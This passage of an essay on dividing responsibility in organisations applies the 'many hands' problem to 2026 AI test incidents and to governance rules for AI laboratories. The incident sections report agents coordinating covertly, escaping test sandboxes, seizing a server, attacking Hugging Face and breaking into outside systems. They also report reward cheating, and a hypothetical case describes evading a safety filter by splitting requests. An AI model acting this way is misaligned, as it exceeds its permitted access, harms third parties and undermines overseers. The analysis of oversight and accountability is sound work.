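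This is encouraging, but it is one workshop with eight people and no comparison group. Doorn acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of holding a workshop or having an ethicist at the project's meetings. The participants also left with different understandings of the result. Some thought they had agreed that ethics was a joint effort, and others that the clinical partners or the management had to coordinate it. If the first group believe that everyone is responsible, there may still be no particular person responsible for each task.

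### What if nobody's views overlap?

Doorn's approach later became a chapter of the book on many hands by van de Poel and his co-authors. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raised a familiar objection to Rawls, that "the overlap may, in fact, be empty" or may not answer the question at hand. People who disagree about what makes a division of tasks fair may also disagree about whether a particular division is fair.

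The workshop suggests that it is often easier to agree that the clinic should test the monitor on patients than to agree on a theory of fairness. Four participants argued mainly about fair workloads, three about the interests of users, and one about efficiency. Their arguments did not determine where they put the tasks. Of the four who cared about workloads, three gave the main responsibility to the clinical tests and the fourth chose software research. One of those who cared about users also chose the clinical tests.

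This shows that an overlap is possible, but a team may not always find one. The eight participants did not agree on everything, even though they all had an engineering background and wanted the project to succeed. An agreement that people accept for different reasons can also break down when circumstances change. If the clinical tests take twice as long as expected, someone who accepted the division because it shared the work fairly will want to reopen it, while someone who accepted it because clinicians know patients best will not. A team should therefore decide in advance who will assign any task that the procedure shows is still in dispute.

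### Partners with unequal power

Even when partners in a network don't give each other orders, some have more power than others. In the sewage project, the laboratory and DHV depended on outside money. A doctoral student can't easily tell a professor to do the safety analysis. As Doorn notes, critics of consensus have long warned that powerful people can present their own interests as the common good.

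Anonymous comments were a sensible precaution against pressure in the ALwEN workshop, and some senior members did worry about overloading the students and postdoctoral researchers. But anonymity did not stop the clinical centre from being outnumbered. It had only one of the eight participants, and the group ended up giving more of the work to the clinical partners. This may well have been right, since they specialised in testing on patients, but a fairer test would have let the centre discuss the extra work with its own staff before agreeing to it. The project management also received more tasks, although one participant said that it sometimes lacked the authority to pass them on.

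People outside the project have even less power. Doorn argues that patients need not take part in dividing the work, as long as someone has the task of looking after their interests. In very early research, such as the nanotechnology that Spruit and colleagues studied, it may be impossible to identify these outsiders.

ALwEN was also an easy case because its companies were not yet competing to sell anything. Doorn expects partners to behave more strategically when they are rivals. Fear of lawsuits may have the same effect, as in a Texas case she retells from an engineering ethics course. In 1982, riggers were hoisting a television antenna onto a tower when equipment on the last section got in the way of the cables. They asked the antenna's manufacturer to help with a redesign, then to let them remove the equipment, and finally to review their own solution. The manufacturer refused each time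 because it had been liable for badly reinstalled equipment on an earlier job and feared liability again if it commented on the riggers' plans. The antenna fell and killed five people. The riggers had underestimated the stress on their bolts by a factor of seven, and the bolts were only half as strong as they should have been.

Discussing fairness would probably not have changed the manufacturer's mind, because checking the plans would have exposed it to a lawsuit and it lost nothing by refusing. A more useful approach would have been a contract requiring the manufacturer to review any change to the lifting plan and specifying who would pay if the review was wrong.

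### Drawing the tasks and their owners

A team can also look for missing tasks by drawing a diagram. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this for safety-critical systems that use AI, such as self-driving cars and medical software. The basic statement is "Actor (A) is responsible for Occurrence (O)". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. An asterisk marks an occurrence that belongs to an AI system. Resources, such as data or a warning signal, have their own symbol, and labelled arrows show who has which role, who uses what, and who is subordinate to whom.

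In their small example, a car watches for pedestrians and a safety driver takes over if necessary.

| Actor | Relationship | Occurrence or resource |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | has the task of | Monitoring for pedestrians on a collision path* |
| Monitoring* | produces | Collision warning |
| Safety driver | uses | Collision warning |
| Safety driver | has the task of | Intervening to prevent a collision |

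The team then goes through the diagram with a list of guidewords, a technique that engineers have long used to find hazards. They check whether any task is missing or assigned to the wrong actor, whether any actor is overloaded, and whether two actors have the same task and might get in each other's way. They also check whether a task could be done too late or only in part. For example, if the warning comes late, the driver will intervene late and may be blamed for a fault in the software. The team can then add the people who designed the software and supplied its training data to the diagram, and ask whose task it is to make sure the warning comes in time.

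In a diagram of the sewage project, a box labelled "check the treated water for unregulated pollutants" would have had no actor attached to it. People at the session could have seen this without working out what each side assumed about the other. But as with a bank's responsibilities map, somebody has to think of the task before anyone can notice that it has no owner. The method also doesn't settle who should take the task, so a team could sensibly draw the diagram first and then use Doorn's procedure to assign any tasks without an owner.

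Ryan and colleagues applied the method to the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. Investigators had already listed what went wrong, so this is weak evidence that the method can prevent accidents. The diagram shows Uber's self-driving unit as a single actor because the public records did not name the individuals behind most of the decisions. An engineer inside the company could have listed those individuals separately.

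They also applied it to a system that some of them were still developing, which estimates a diabetes patient's risk of complications over the next six months. Its training data came from patient records that unknown staff at many clinics had kept over several years. The diagram can show those people only as an unspecified number of actors, and it is too late to give them a task. But the developers can still make one of themselves responsible for checking the records.

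## The AI test incidents of 2026: many hands inside AI laboratories

The developers of the diabetes system could not identify the clinic staff whose records it had learned from. Helen Nissenbaum described a similar difficulty in 1996, when programmers still wrote most software rule by rule. She found many hands at several levels: companies where no one person makes every decision about a program, separate groups of engineers who write or borrow its parts, the other programs it depends on, and the hardware it runs on. Many hands was one of her four barriers to accountability in computing, along with treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it.

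*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) extends this account to machine learning. A bias can enter with the choice of data and grow at each later stage. Developers also build on models that other companies have trained, so a single component may already be the work of many hands. Still, the paper calls tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge", which means responsibility exists even though it is hard to find.

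Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, adds the people who rank a model's answers, write its guiding principles and set the thresholds for its safety tests. Together with the staff who appear in the incident reports of 2026, the list from data to release looks roughly like this:

1. the people who wrote the data, most of whom have never heard of the project, and the staff who selected it
2. the researchers who design and train the model
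3. the engineers who build practice tasks on which the model earns rewards, and the reviewers who check those tasks
4. the people who rank its answers and write its principles
5. the testers, inside and outside the company
6. the staff who keep the tests isolated and respond to alarms
7. the executives who decide whether to release it

In many software companies, a product manager coordinates such people and decides what gets built first. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States who used generative AI or built it into products, and surveyed 303 people in product jobs in several countries. Some interviewees, usually at larger companies, assumed that other teams were making sure AI was used responsibly. One said he trusted that his colleagues had "already approved this". Smith and colleagues don't count how many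 thought so. Earlier research, however, had found that engineers and designers expected product managers to make these decisions.

In the survey, 77 percent of respondents said it was unclear what responsibility looked like, and only 14 percent had tested a system by attacking it. The odds of such testing were 14 times higher where the employer had a policy on generative AI, though companies that take testing seriously may also be more likely to write policies. Few respondents worked at frontier AI laboratories, so the study shows how responsibility can become unclear around AI products but doesn't establish that this happened in the incidents below.

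### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with computer tools. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without the internet, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

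OpenAI ran the test itself and left off the safeguards that protect its public products because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble but did not use them on this test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company writes that "we" did or failed to do these things and does not name any office that decided them.

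People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the attack, as OpenAI's technical report acknowledges.

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report does not say whom the team told |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alarm to agents using a message board and moving through the network | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
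| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server | OpenAI took the server offline, then rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found |
| 7 July | The leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped that the message board existed or what it meant | OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 19 July | An alarm showed unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |

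Whoever approved the restart on 7 July clearly meets the causal condition, because the attack came from tests that OpenAI launched from that day on. The epistemic condition is harder to assess. On-call staff had found a message board more than a week earlier, but the leaders did not know about it. This is structural secrecy, and it partly excuses the leaders. But they had just learned that agents had seized a company server during a test. They fixed the weaknesses but apparently did not find out why the agents had been looking for them, which would probably have led them to the June alarm. Their ignorance therefore looks negligent, although they could fairly say that the agents later used a flaw nobody had known about.

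The on-call staff are harder to judge. They knew roughly what the agents were doing, and stopping the test might have prevented the attack, unless OpenAI had restarted the test as it did in July. The report does not give their reasons or identify who acted on their advice. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were vague. If nobody had told the staff when to stop a run, some of the blame belongs to whoever should have written those instructions.

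OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary on the same day. The report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary states that they "should have". In the summary, OpenAI therefore concedes that an earlier response was possible and also that someone at the company fell short of a duty, though neither document identifies whose duty it was.

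The choice of tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. METR found that many of the agents involved had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, which the test's developers had included unintentionally. A test of growing abilities needs some tasks that no model can do yet, so an unsolved task is not necessarily broken. But someone could have checked whether those 198 had solutions before letting agents work on them for days.

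METR's investigation does not identify the missing roles. It covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and left out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. According to The Decoder, METR's wider proposals for such inquiries include asking which safeguards were active and whether the developer's remedies would address the root causes. It would also help to ask who had the authority to switch those safeguards on.

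### Anthropic's four cases and a government test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, in a September assessment.

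An outside company, Irregular, had built all four tests. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but the internet was connected. It also did not tell them which systems were off limits. In July, Anthropic attributed the connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. It did not name any role at either company. Its accounts do not establish whose job it was to close the connection, who should have checked it, or what each company thought the other had done.

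The missing roles matter for judging the excuses. If Irregular agreed to seal the environment and confirmed that it was sealed, Anthropic's staff have a fairly good excuse. If the two companies never settled who would check, the people who arranged the partnership bear design responsibility, much as at the boundary between BAE and the Nimrod project team. Either way, Anthropic had removed its usual safeguards against hacking. It says this is safe only if the test is properly contained, so whoever approved the removal had a strong reason to ask for proof of containment.

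Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some risky tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The four cases involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If reviewers had read a random 1 percent of all transcripts, they would have had about a 7 percent chance of seeing at least one of the seven (1 − 0.99⁷).

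People could have stopped these runs only if they had known about them. One model stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real. Another, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The person who designed that test should explain why it had no workable exit.

Anthropic said it was following a "blameless postmortem" culture and approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". As a promise about the future, this is how Michael Davis thinks engineers should take responsibility. The approach also resembles aviation's just culture. But investigators can still identify which office was supposed to check the connection without assigning blame, and anyone redesigning the process needs to know that.

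The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident with Claude Mythos 5, this time with a deliberate internet connection. According to Anthropic, the model again ran without cyber safeguards and took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic supplies such testers with models whose safeguards it has reduced, so both organizations had a part in the decision to run the model that way. Anthropic's August account does not say who was watching the run or who could have ended it. Because the connection was deliberate, those involved cannot claim they were unaware of it and must instead argue that they supervised the model closely enough for the risk.

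### The model's behaviour and the people behind it

Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a part in the death but intends nothing. Saying that the model went rogue in incidents like these makes the same mistake, and Singhal argues that laboratories' safety policies and some recent laws encourage it by treating the model as responsible for its failures. The machine then absorbs the blame and protects the people behind it, the reverse of a moral crumple zone. Singhal wants incident reports to state who decided, as well as what the model did.

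The 2026 reports give this complaint some support, although Singhal does not discuss them. Anthropic's September assessment analyses the models' reasoning in great detail, with replays and measurements of their internal states, but covers the open connection in only a few sentences. OpenAI quotes its agents at length but gives no reason for the on-call advice of 27 June.

The models' behaviour still matters. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent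 for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates depend on the simulation. Still, if the faulty set-up explained everything, the models should have behaved much more alike.

Anthropic's cases therefore need both explanations. No model would have reached a real company without the open connection, but a more cautious model might have done no harm with it. The institute's test is further evidence that the model's behaviour matters, because the connection in that test was intentional.

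Attributing an incident to human error can also mislead. "Misconfiguration" was the more comfortable diagnosis for a company that sells the model, but it turned out to be incomplete.

Human decisions can also contribute to misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not succeed, and another version without them. Staff suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the second version much more usable. Anthropic chose the second version, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests, a difference within the usual variation. The company now says that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

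The people who made that choice contributed causally, though nobody can say how much. Their ignorance seems largely excusable, since their evidence was weak and mixed. Other decisions in training are harder to excuse. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about flawed practice tasks as false alarms, and OpenAI found that it had rewarded agents for cheating. An investigator who starts from the model's behaviour can therefore still find the people responsible, in this case training staff whom an inquiry into the test's configuration alone would have missed.

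### Investigations by the states

In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Investigators are likely to ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, a question close to the epistemic condition but applied to a company. OpenAI can argue that nobody could have expected this attack, which it described in its report as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization. By Thompson's standard, though, it is enough that a mistake of that kind was probable. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission in May and taken over a server in June, so a further escape was much easier to foresee than an attack on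 Hugging Face in particular.

If a case went to trial, a judgment against OpenAI would not settle which of its employees should have acted. But unlike the Boeing families, the plaintiffs could get sworn testimony from the people involved about why the test continued after 27 June and who approved restarting it in July.

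## Rules and proposals for dividing responsibility inside frontier AI laboratories

The companies' accounts of the 2026 incidents seldom identify the office that was supposed to check a connection or approve a restart. Rules about such offices already existed. In July 2025 the European Union published a *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, which independent experts had drafted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 of the ten in its safety chapter concerns who inside a company is responsible for "systemic risks", the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause, for example by helping someone make a chemical weapon.

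### Four roles

| Role | What the holder does | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or product development, with operational managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Carries out risk assessments, and helps and checks the owners | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer |
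| Assurance | Tells the board whether all this is adequate | For example, a head of internal audit, with help from outside auditors where appropriate |

The people whose work creates a risk are responsible for managing it. A head of research can't leave safety to a safety department, because managing risk is part of running research. The head of research then makes operational managers responsible for the risks in their own areas, so responsibility extends to people who know the model well.

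The code bars the executive who monitors the risk from also running research or product development. The Challenger launch shows why, since Robert Lund had to judge it first as an engineer and then as a manager. Two different executives would make those judgments under the code.

The code requires clear responsibilities at every level, but a company doesn't have to follow this layout to meet that requirement. A company that adopts all four arrangements is presumed to have met it. A laboratory could let its head of research do the monitoring, but it would then have to persuade the regulator that this suited its risks. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as making one board member responsible for oversight.

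The board must also make sure that the people in these roles get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer needs computing power to run the model and repeat any test that looks wrong. Unlike an airline's accountable executive, though, the risk officer doesn't control the budget, so the company can still refuse a request for more testers.

Companies must also promote a "healthy risk culture". Signs of one include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, open challenges to decisions, and anonymous surveys in which people say they are comfortable raising concerns. No particular sign is required. A survey helps only if somebody has to act on the results, as Boeing's survey on undue pressure showed.

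The most important omission is the power to stop a release. Under Commitment 4, a company must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before it goes ahead, but Commitment 8 doesn't give that decision to any of the four roles. The monitoring executive can object, but the code doesn't specify what must happen as a result.

### Who has signed, and what a breach costs

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not a signatory. Signing is voluntary, but companies that haven't signed must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter far more demanding than current industry practice and thinks it could make AI safer if enough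 companies adopt it.

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and in serious cases ask it to withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The AI Office prefers to start with what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of the riskiest models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

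By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the test incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that the AI Act may not cover a model that escapes from a test. The voluntary code applies to serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved. But a company's promises under the code may go further than the law the EU can enforce.

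The required incident report must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, what led to them, and any safeguards that failed. It doesn't have to state who approved the test or left a safeguard off, a weakness that Singhal would recognize. Companies must separately keep a record of their "key decisions" on managing risk and be able to show it to the AI Office, so an investigator has to ask for that record to find out who decided.

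The company, not the people in the four roles, pays any fine. Unlike British bank regulators, the AI Office does not approve those people before they start.

### Who decides at three laboratories

Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies describe how a company will test for severe risks, what it will do about them, and how it will hold itself accountable. The companies revise them often. In the versions that the three best-known laboratories published in 2025, the division of work was roughly this:

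| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk or recommends | Staff report on the model's capabilities and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders | Staff prepare a safety case |
| Who decides on release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone he designates | A corporate governance body, such as an internal safety council |
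| Who else can halt it | The board, which must learn of the decision before the release | The board, which can reverse the decision | The framework names nobody |

Anthropic comes closest to making one person responsible for safety. Its Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide on releases, oversees how the company carries out its policy, and receives reports of breaches. But the policy did not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Holding both posts would be hard to reconcile with the EU code's later rule on monitoring, unless another executive did the monitoring.

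OpenAI separates advice from decisions most clearly. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive can reject them and accept the remaining risk, so it is easy to identify who decided. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compares laboratories in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and urges OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the advisory group.

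That would give the group a veto, though its members would still be company leaders whose careers depend on the chief executive. OpenAI might do more good with a smaller change, requiring the chief executive to explain any override in writing to the board's safety committee before the release. This would leave a record of the objection and who rejected it.

It is hard to tell from Google DeepMind's framework who must explain a decision. A council can have more expertise than any one executive, but if it approves a dangerous model, each member can make the same excuses as a member of a voting board. Making the chair responsible for explaining the council's decisions would help, even if the members still voted.

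### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitment's four layers.

1. The company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training as well as in use. These should also keep models from hacking other systems.
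2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that problems get fixed.

The accord resembles the EU code but is vaguer about who is responsible. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a requirement that companies "empower an internal team", but the quoted wording doesn't prohibit putting that team under the head of research. The accord's main advantage is that Meta, which is missing from the EU list, has signed it.

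The accord has no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), said that the companies would be "policing each other". That seems optimistic, because a company can't see inside a rival's tests, and if it did find a problem, it might have the same one. In October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the government's AI task force told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the accord contains no means of carrying out that threat.

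In December the companies agreed on deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same day. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to audit against. This gap could be useful if the auditors help improve the standards, but they could also end up checking rules that the company wrote to be easy to pass. No date is fixed for finishing the audits.

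The company also chooses its auditor, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities. Two laboratories have tried to give outsiders both more independence and better information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to embed assessors within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

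Assessors who work inside the company could discover much that an ordinary auditor would miss, such as an alarm that on-call staff had discussed and set aside. They answer to another employer, so they can report what they find with less fear for their jobs. However, the arrangements as announced let them report on a release but not stop it. An assessor whose agreed scope covers only finished models also won't see how the company runs its tests.

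### A release planned for Thursday

Suppose a laboratory that follows the EU code plans to release a model on Thursday. Its framework requires a filter that blocks at least 99 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks. In tests the filter blocked 1,986 of 2,000 such requests, or 99.3 percent, and the laboratory completed its risk assessment. On the Monday before the release, a tester, Lena, discovers that the filter blocks only 60 percent of requests when an attacker spreads them over several messages. She tells the manager in charge of the filter. He thinks few attackers will bother, and a repair would take two weeks.

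He has not done the arithmetic. If even one attacker in 100 splits up the requests, the filter blocks about 98.9 percent overall and misses its target. If one in ten does, it blocks about 95 percent.

| Role-holder | What he or she knows by Thursday | What he or she can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Filter manager (ownership, at the operational level) | Both results | He can refuse to call the filter ready, if his superior gave him that power |
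| Head of product (ownership) | The 99.3 percent, and a line in the weekly summary about a "minor issue" | She can delay the release |
| Chief risk officer (support and monitoring) | The 99.3 percent | He can object and go to the board |
| Head of internal audit (assurance) | Whether last quarter's tests followed the procedure | She can warn the board's committee |
| Board committee (oversight) | What the executives told it at its last meeting | It can order a delay, but it next meets in three weeks |

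If the company releases the model and a criminal uses the trick to break into a hospital, the filter manager and the head of product are both responsible, so there is no responsibility gap. The filter manager knew the danger and played it down. The head of product had a reason to ask what the "minor issue" was, and asking would have taken five minutes. Her ignorance is negligent, as Carlos Abarca's was at TSB.

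The chief risk officer has a better excuse. The code entitles him to the information he needs, but he can't request a result he doesn't know exists. Whether he should have known depends on whether he had set up a way for late results to reach him. The head of audit and the committee are probably blameless for this release, though both might have noticed earlier that the company had no such procedure.

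All five roles in the table are filled, and several things still belong to nobody:

- telling the chief risk officer about a result that arrives after the risk assessment
- deciding whether that result reopens the assessment
- settling a disagreement between the head of product and the chief risk officer
- taking the model back after the release, and approving its return

A laboratory can assign these responsibilities itself. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for a hypothetical developer, includes a section on risk responsibility where such rules would fit. A workable rule might be that staff report any failed test to the chief risk officer the same day and hold the release until the officer answers in writing. Only the chief executive could overrule that answer, in a note to the board committee. This rule adds very little work when the tests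 go well.

Thursday is also late for the first serious decision, because by then employees may have used the model for months and testers may have run it without its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before employees start using a model widely. The same reasoning applies to dangerous tests, since the 2026 incidents happened before or apart from any release. Someone should have to approve each dangerous test, after seeing proof that it is sealed off.

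### Where Lena can turn

Lena could go to a regulator if her manager ignored her. The EU code's examples of a healthy risk culture include reminding workers of the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who have reasonable grounds to believe the information they give the authorities about systemic risks. Because these are examples of good practice, the code alone would not give Lena a legal claim if the company fired her. The AI Act gives more protection by extending the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler.

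In the United States, the main law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that probably includes Lena. It may not cover a product engineer who noticed the same fault by accident, although California's general whistleblower law protects workers who report suspected lawbreaking.

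Lena must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the company has broken the Act. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a leaky filter might not qualify. The second ground may suit her case better, because large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Releasing the model with a filter that misses a published target could be a violation.

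Protecting staff from retaliation doesn't ensure that anyone listens to them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. California's law partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation, and report the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. These reports make it hard for directors to claim that nobody told them about a problem, but a quarterly report can come too late when a release is only days away.

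### Three lines of defence

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, who studies how AI companies manage risk, proposes that they adopt a structure already used by banks and other large companies. Research and product teams form the first line, because they create the risks and have to manage them. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line and advise and challenge these teams. Internal auditors form the third line and report to the board, not to the managers they check. The EU roles of ownership, monitoring and assurance correspond closely to these lines.

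Schuett argues that the structure exposes gaps, such as a risk that each team thinks another is handling. In a later paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), he adds that auditors can give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks than senior managers do, and can receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the quality of the work depends on the auditors' ability to spot a practice that doesn't work.

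British banks had three lines of defence before 2008 and failed anyway. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards thought the model had given banks false confidence and blurred responsibility, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. This is a serious warning for AI laboratories, where the researchers who build the models have most of the prestige. The structure can still be useful, but a second line that can only advise may add three signatures to a release without providing a real check. The power to delay a release would give the risk officer some of the status that bank risk staff lacked.

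### Named executives and personal liability

Another proposal would copy the British bank regime by making a named executive answer for each area, with a duty to take reasonable steps. At OpenAI, one executive's statement of responsibilities might have included keeping agents inside their test environments. Investigators could then have asked that executive what he or she had checked before the tests resumed in July.

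Many useful steps in AI are already familiar from other work, which weakens a possible objection that nobody knows what steps are reasonable in such a new field, whereas bankers have had centuries to learn. For example, an AI executive doesn't need a theory of machine behaviour to ask whether anyone has checked that a test is disconnected from the internet.

Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, wants AI executives to face personal legal consequences, but leaves open whether these should be civil or criminal. He co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements, and says that his legal responsibility for their safety kept him awake at night and that his customers benefited. He would punish executives who release systems they know pose serious risks, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems, but would not punish them for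 a bad outcome alone. Tsetis invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he does not appear hostile to the industry, though he also expects liability to build trust that would make his investments more valuable.

American food and drug law has gone further than he proposes. Inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, and found them again when they returned. Prosecutors charged the company's president, John Park, who said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had failed to, not that he knew about it. An executive could still escape conviction by showing that he had been powerless to prevent or correct the violation.

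The rule deals well with an executive's claim that nobody told him, and it still allows compulsion as an excuse. But Park was fined only $250, and it would be much harder to justify sending someone to prison on the same basis, because a court could punish an executive who had been careful and unlucky. Civil liability has a different problem, because companies can often reimburse their executives for damages or insure them, in which case the responsible person pays nothing.

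The first objection to all these proposals, raised by people who might have to take the job, is that a company could appoint a safety officer, give her no power, and blame her publicly when something goes wrong. The case of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, shows part of the danger. In 2016 hackers stole the data of about 57 million riders and drivers, and in 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of concealing the theft and obstructing an investigation. He was not powerless or innocent, but prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, who had also known of the theft.

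The EU code handles this well by making the heads of research and product own the risk, while the safety executive only monitors it. A liability law could follow the same division. The head of product would be liable for releasing a dangerous model, and the chief risk officer for failing to assess it properly or for hiding what she found. If the chief executive overruled her written objection, he would be liable for the release. Nobody should accept the post of chief risk officer without at least the power to take such an objection to the board.

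Others worry that fear of punishment would silence people. Tsetis argues instead that executives with something to lose make sure bad news reaches them early. Who is right depends on how the law is written. If executives are liable only for risks they know about, they have a reason not to be told, and staff will learn to report problems by telephone to avoid a written record. Thompson refuses to excuse ignorance arranged in this way. A duty to take reasonable steps removes the advantage of not knowing, because avoiding the report is itself a breach. The law should also protect testers and engineers who report honest mistakes, as European aviation rules do, and count an executive's prompt disclosure in their favour.

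The remaining objection is that executives know less about a model than the people who train and test it. Lena knew more about the filter than any executive, and a law can't give a chief executive the expertise to interpret her results. But it can require the chief executive to ensure that such results reach someone who understands them and can delay the release. An executive who had set up and used that channel would have a sound defence, even if Lena's manager had lied to everyone.
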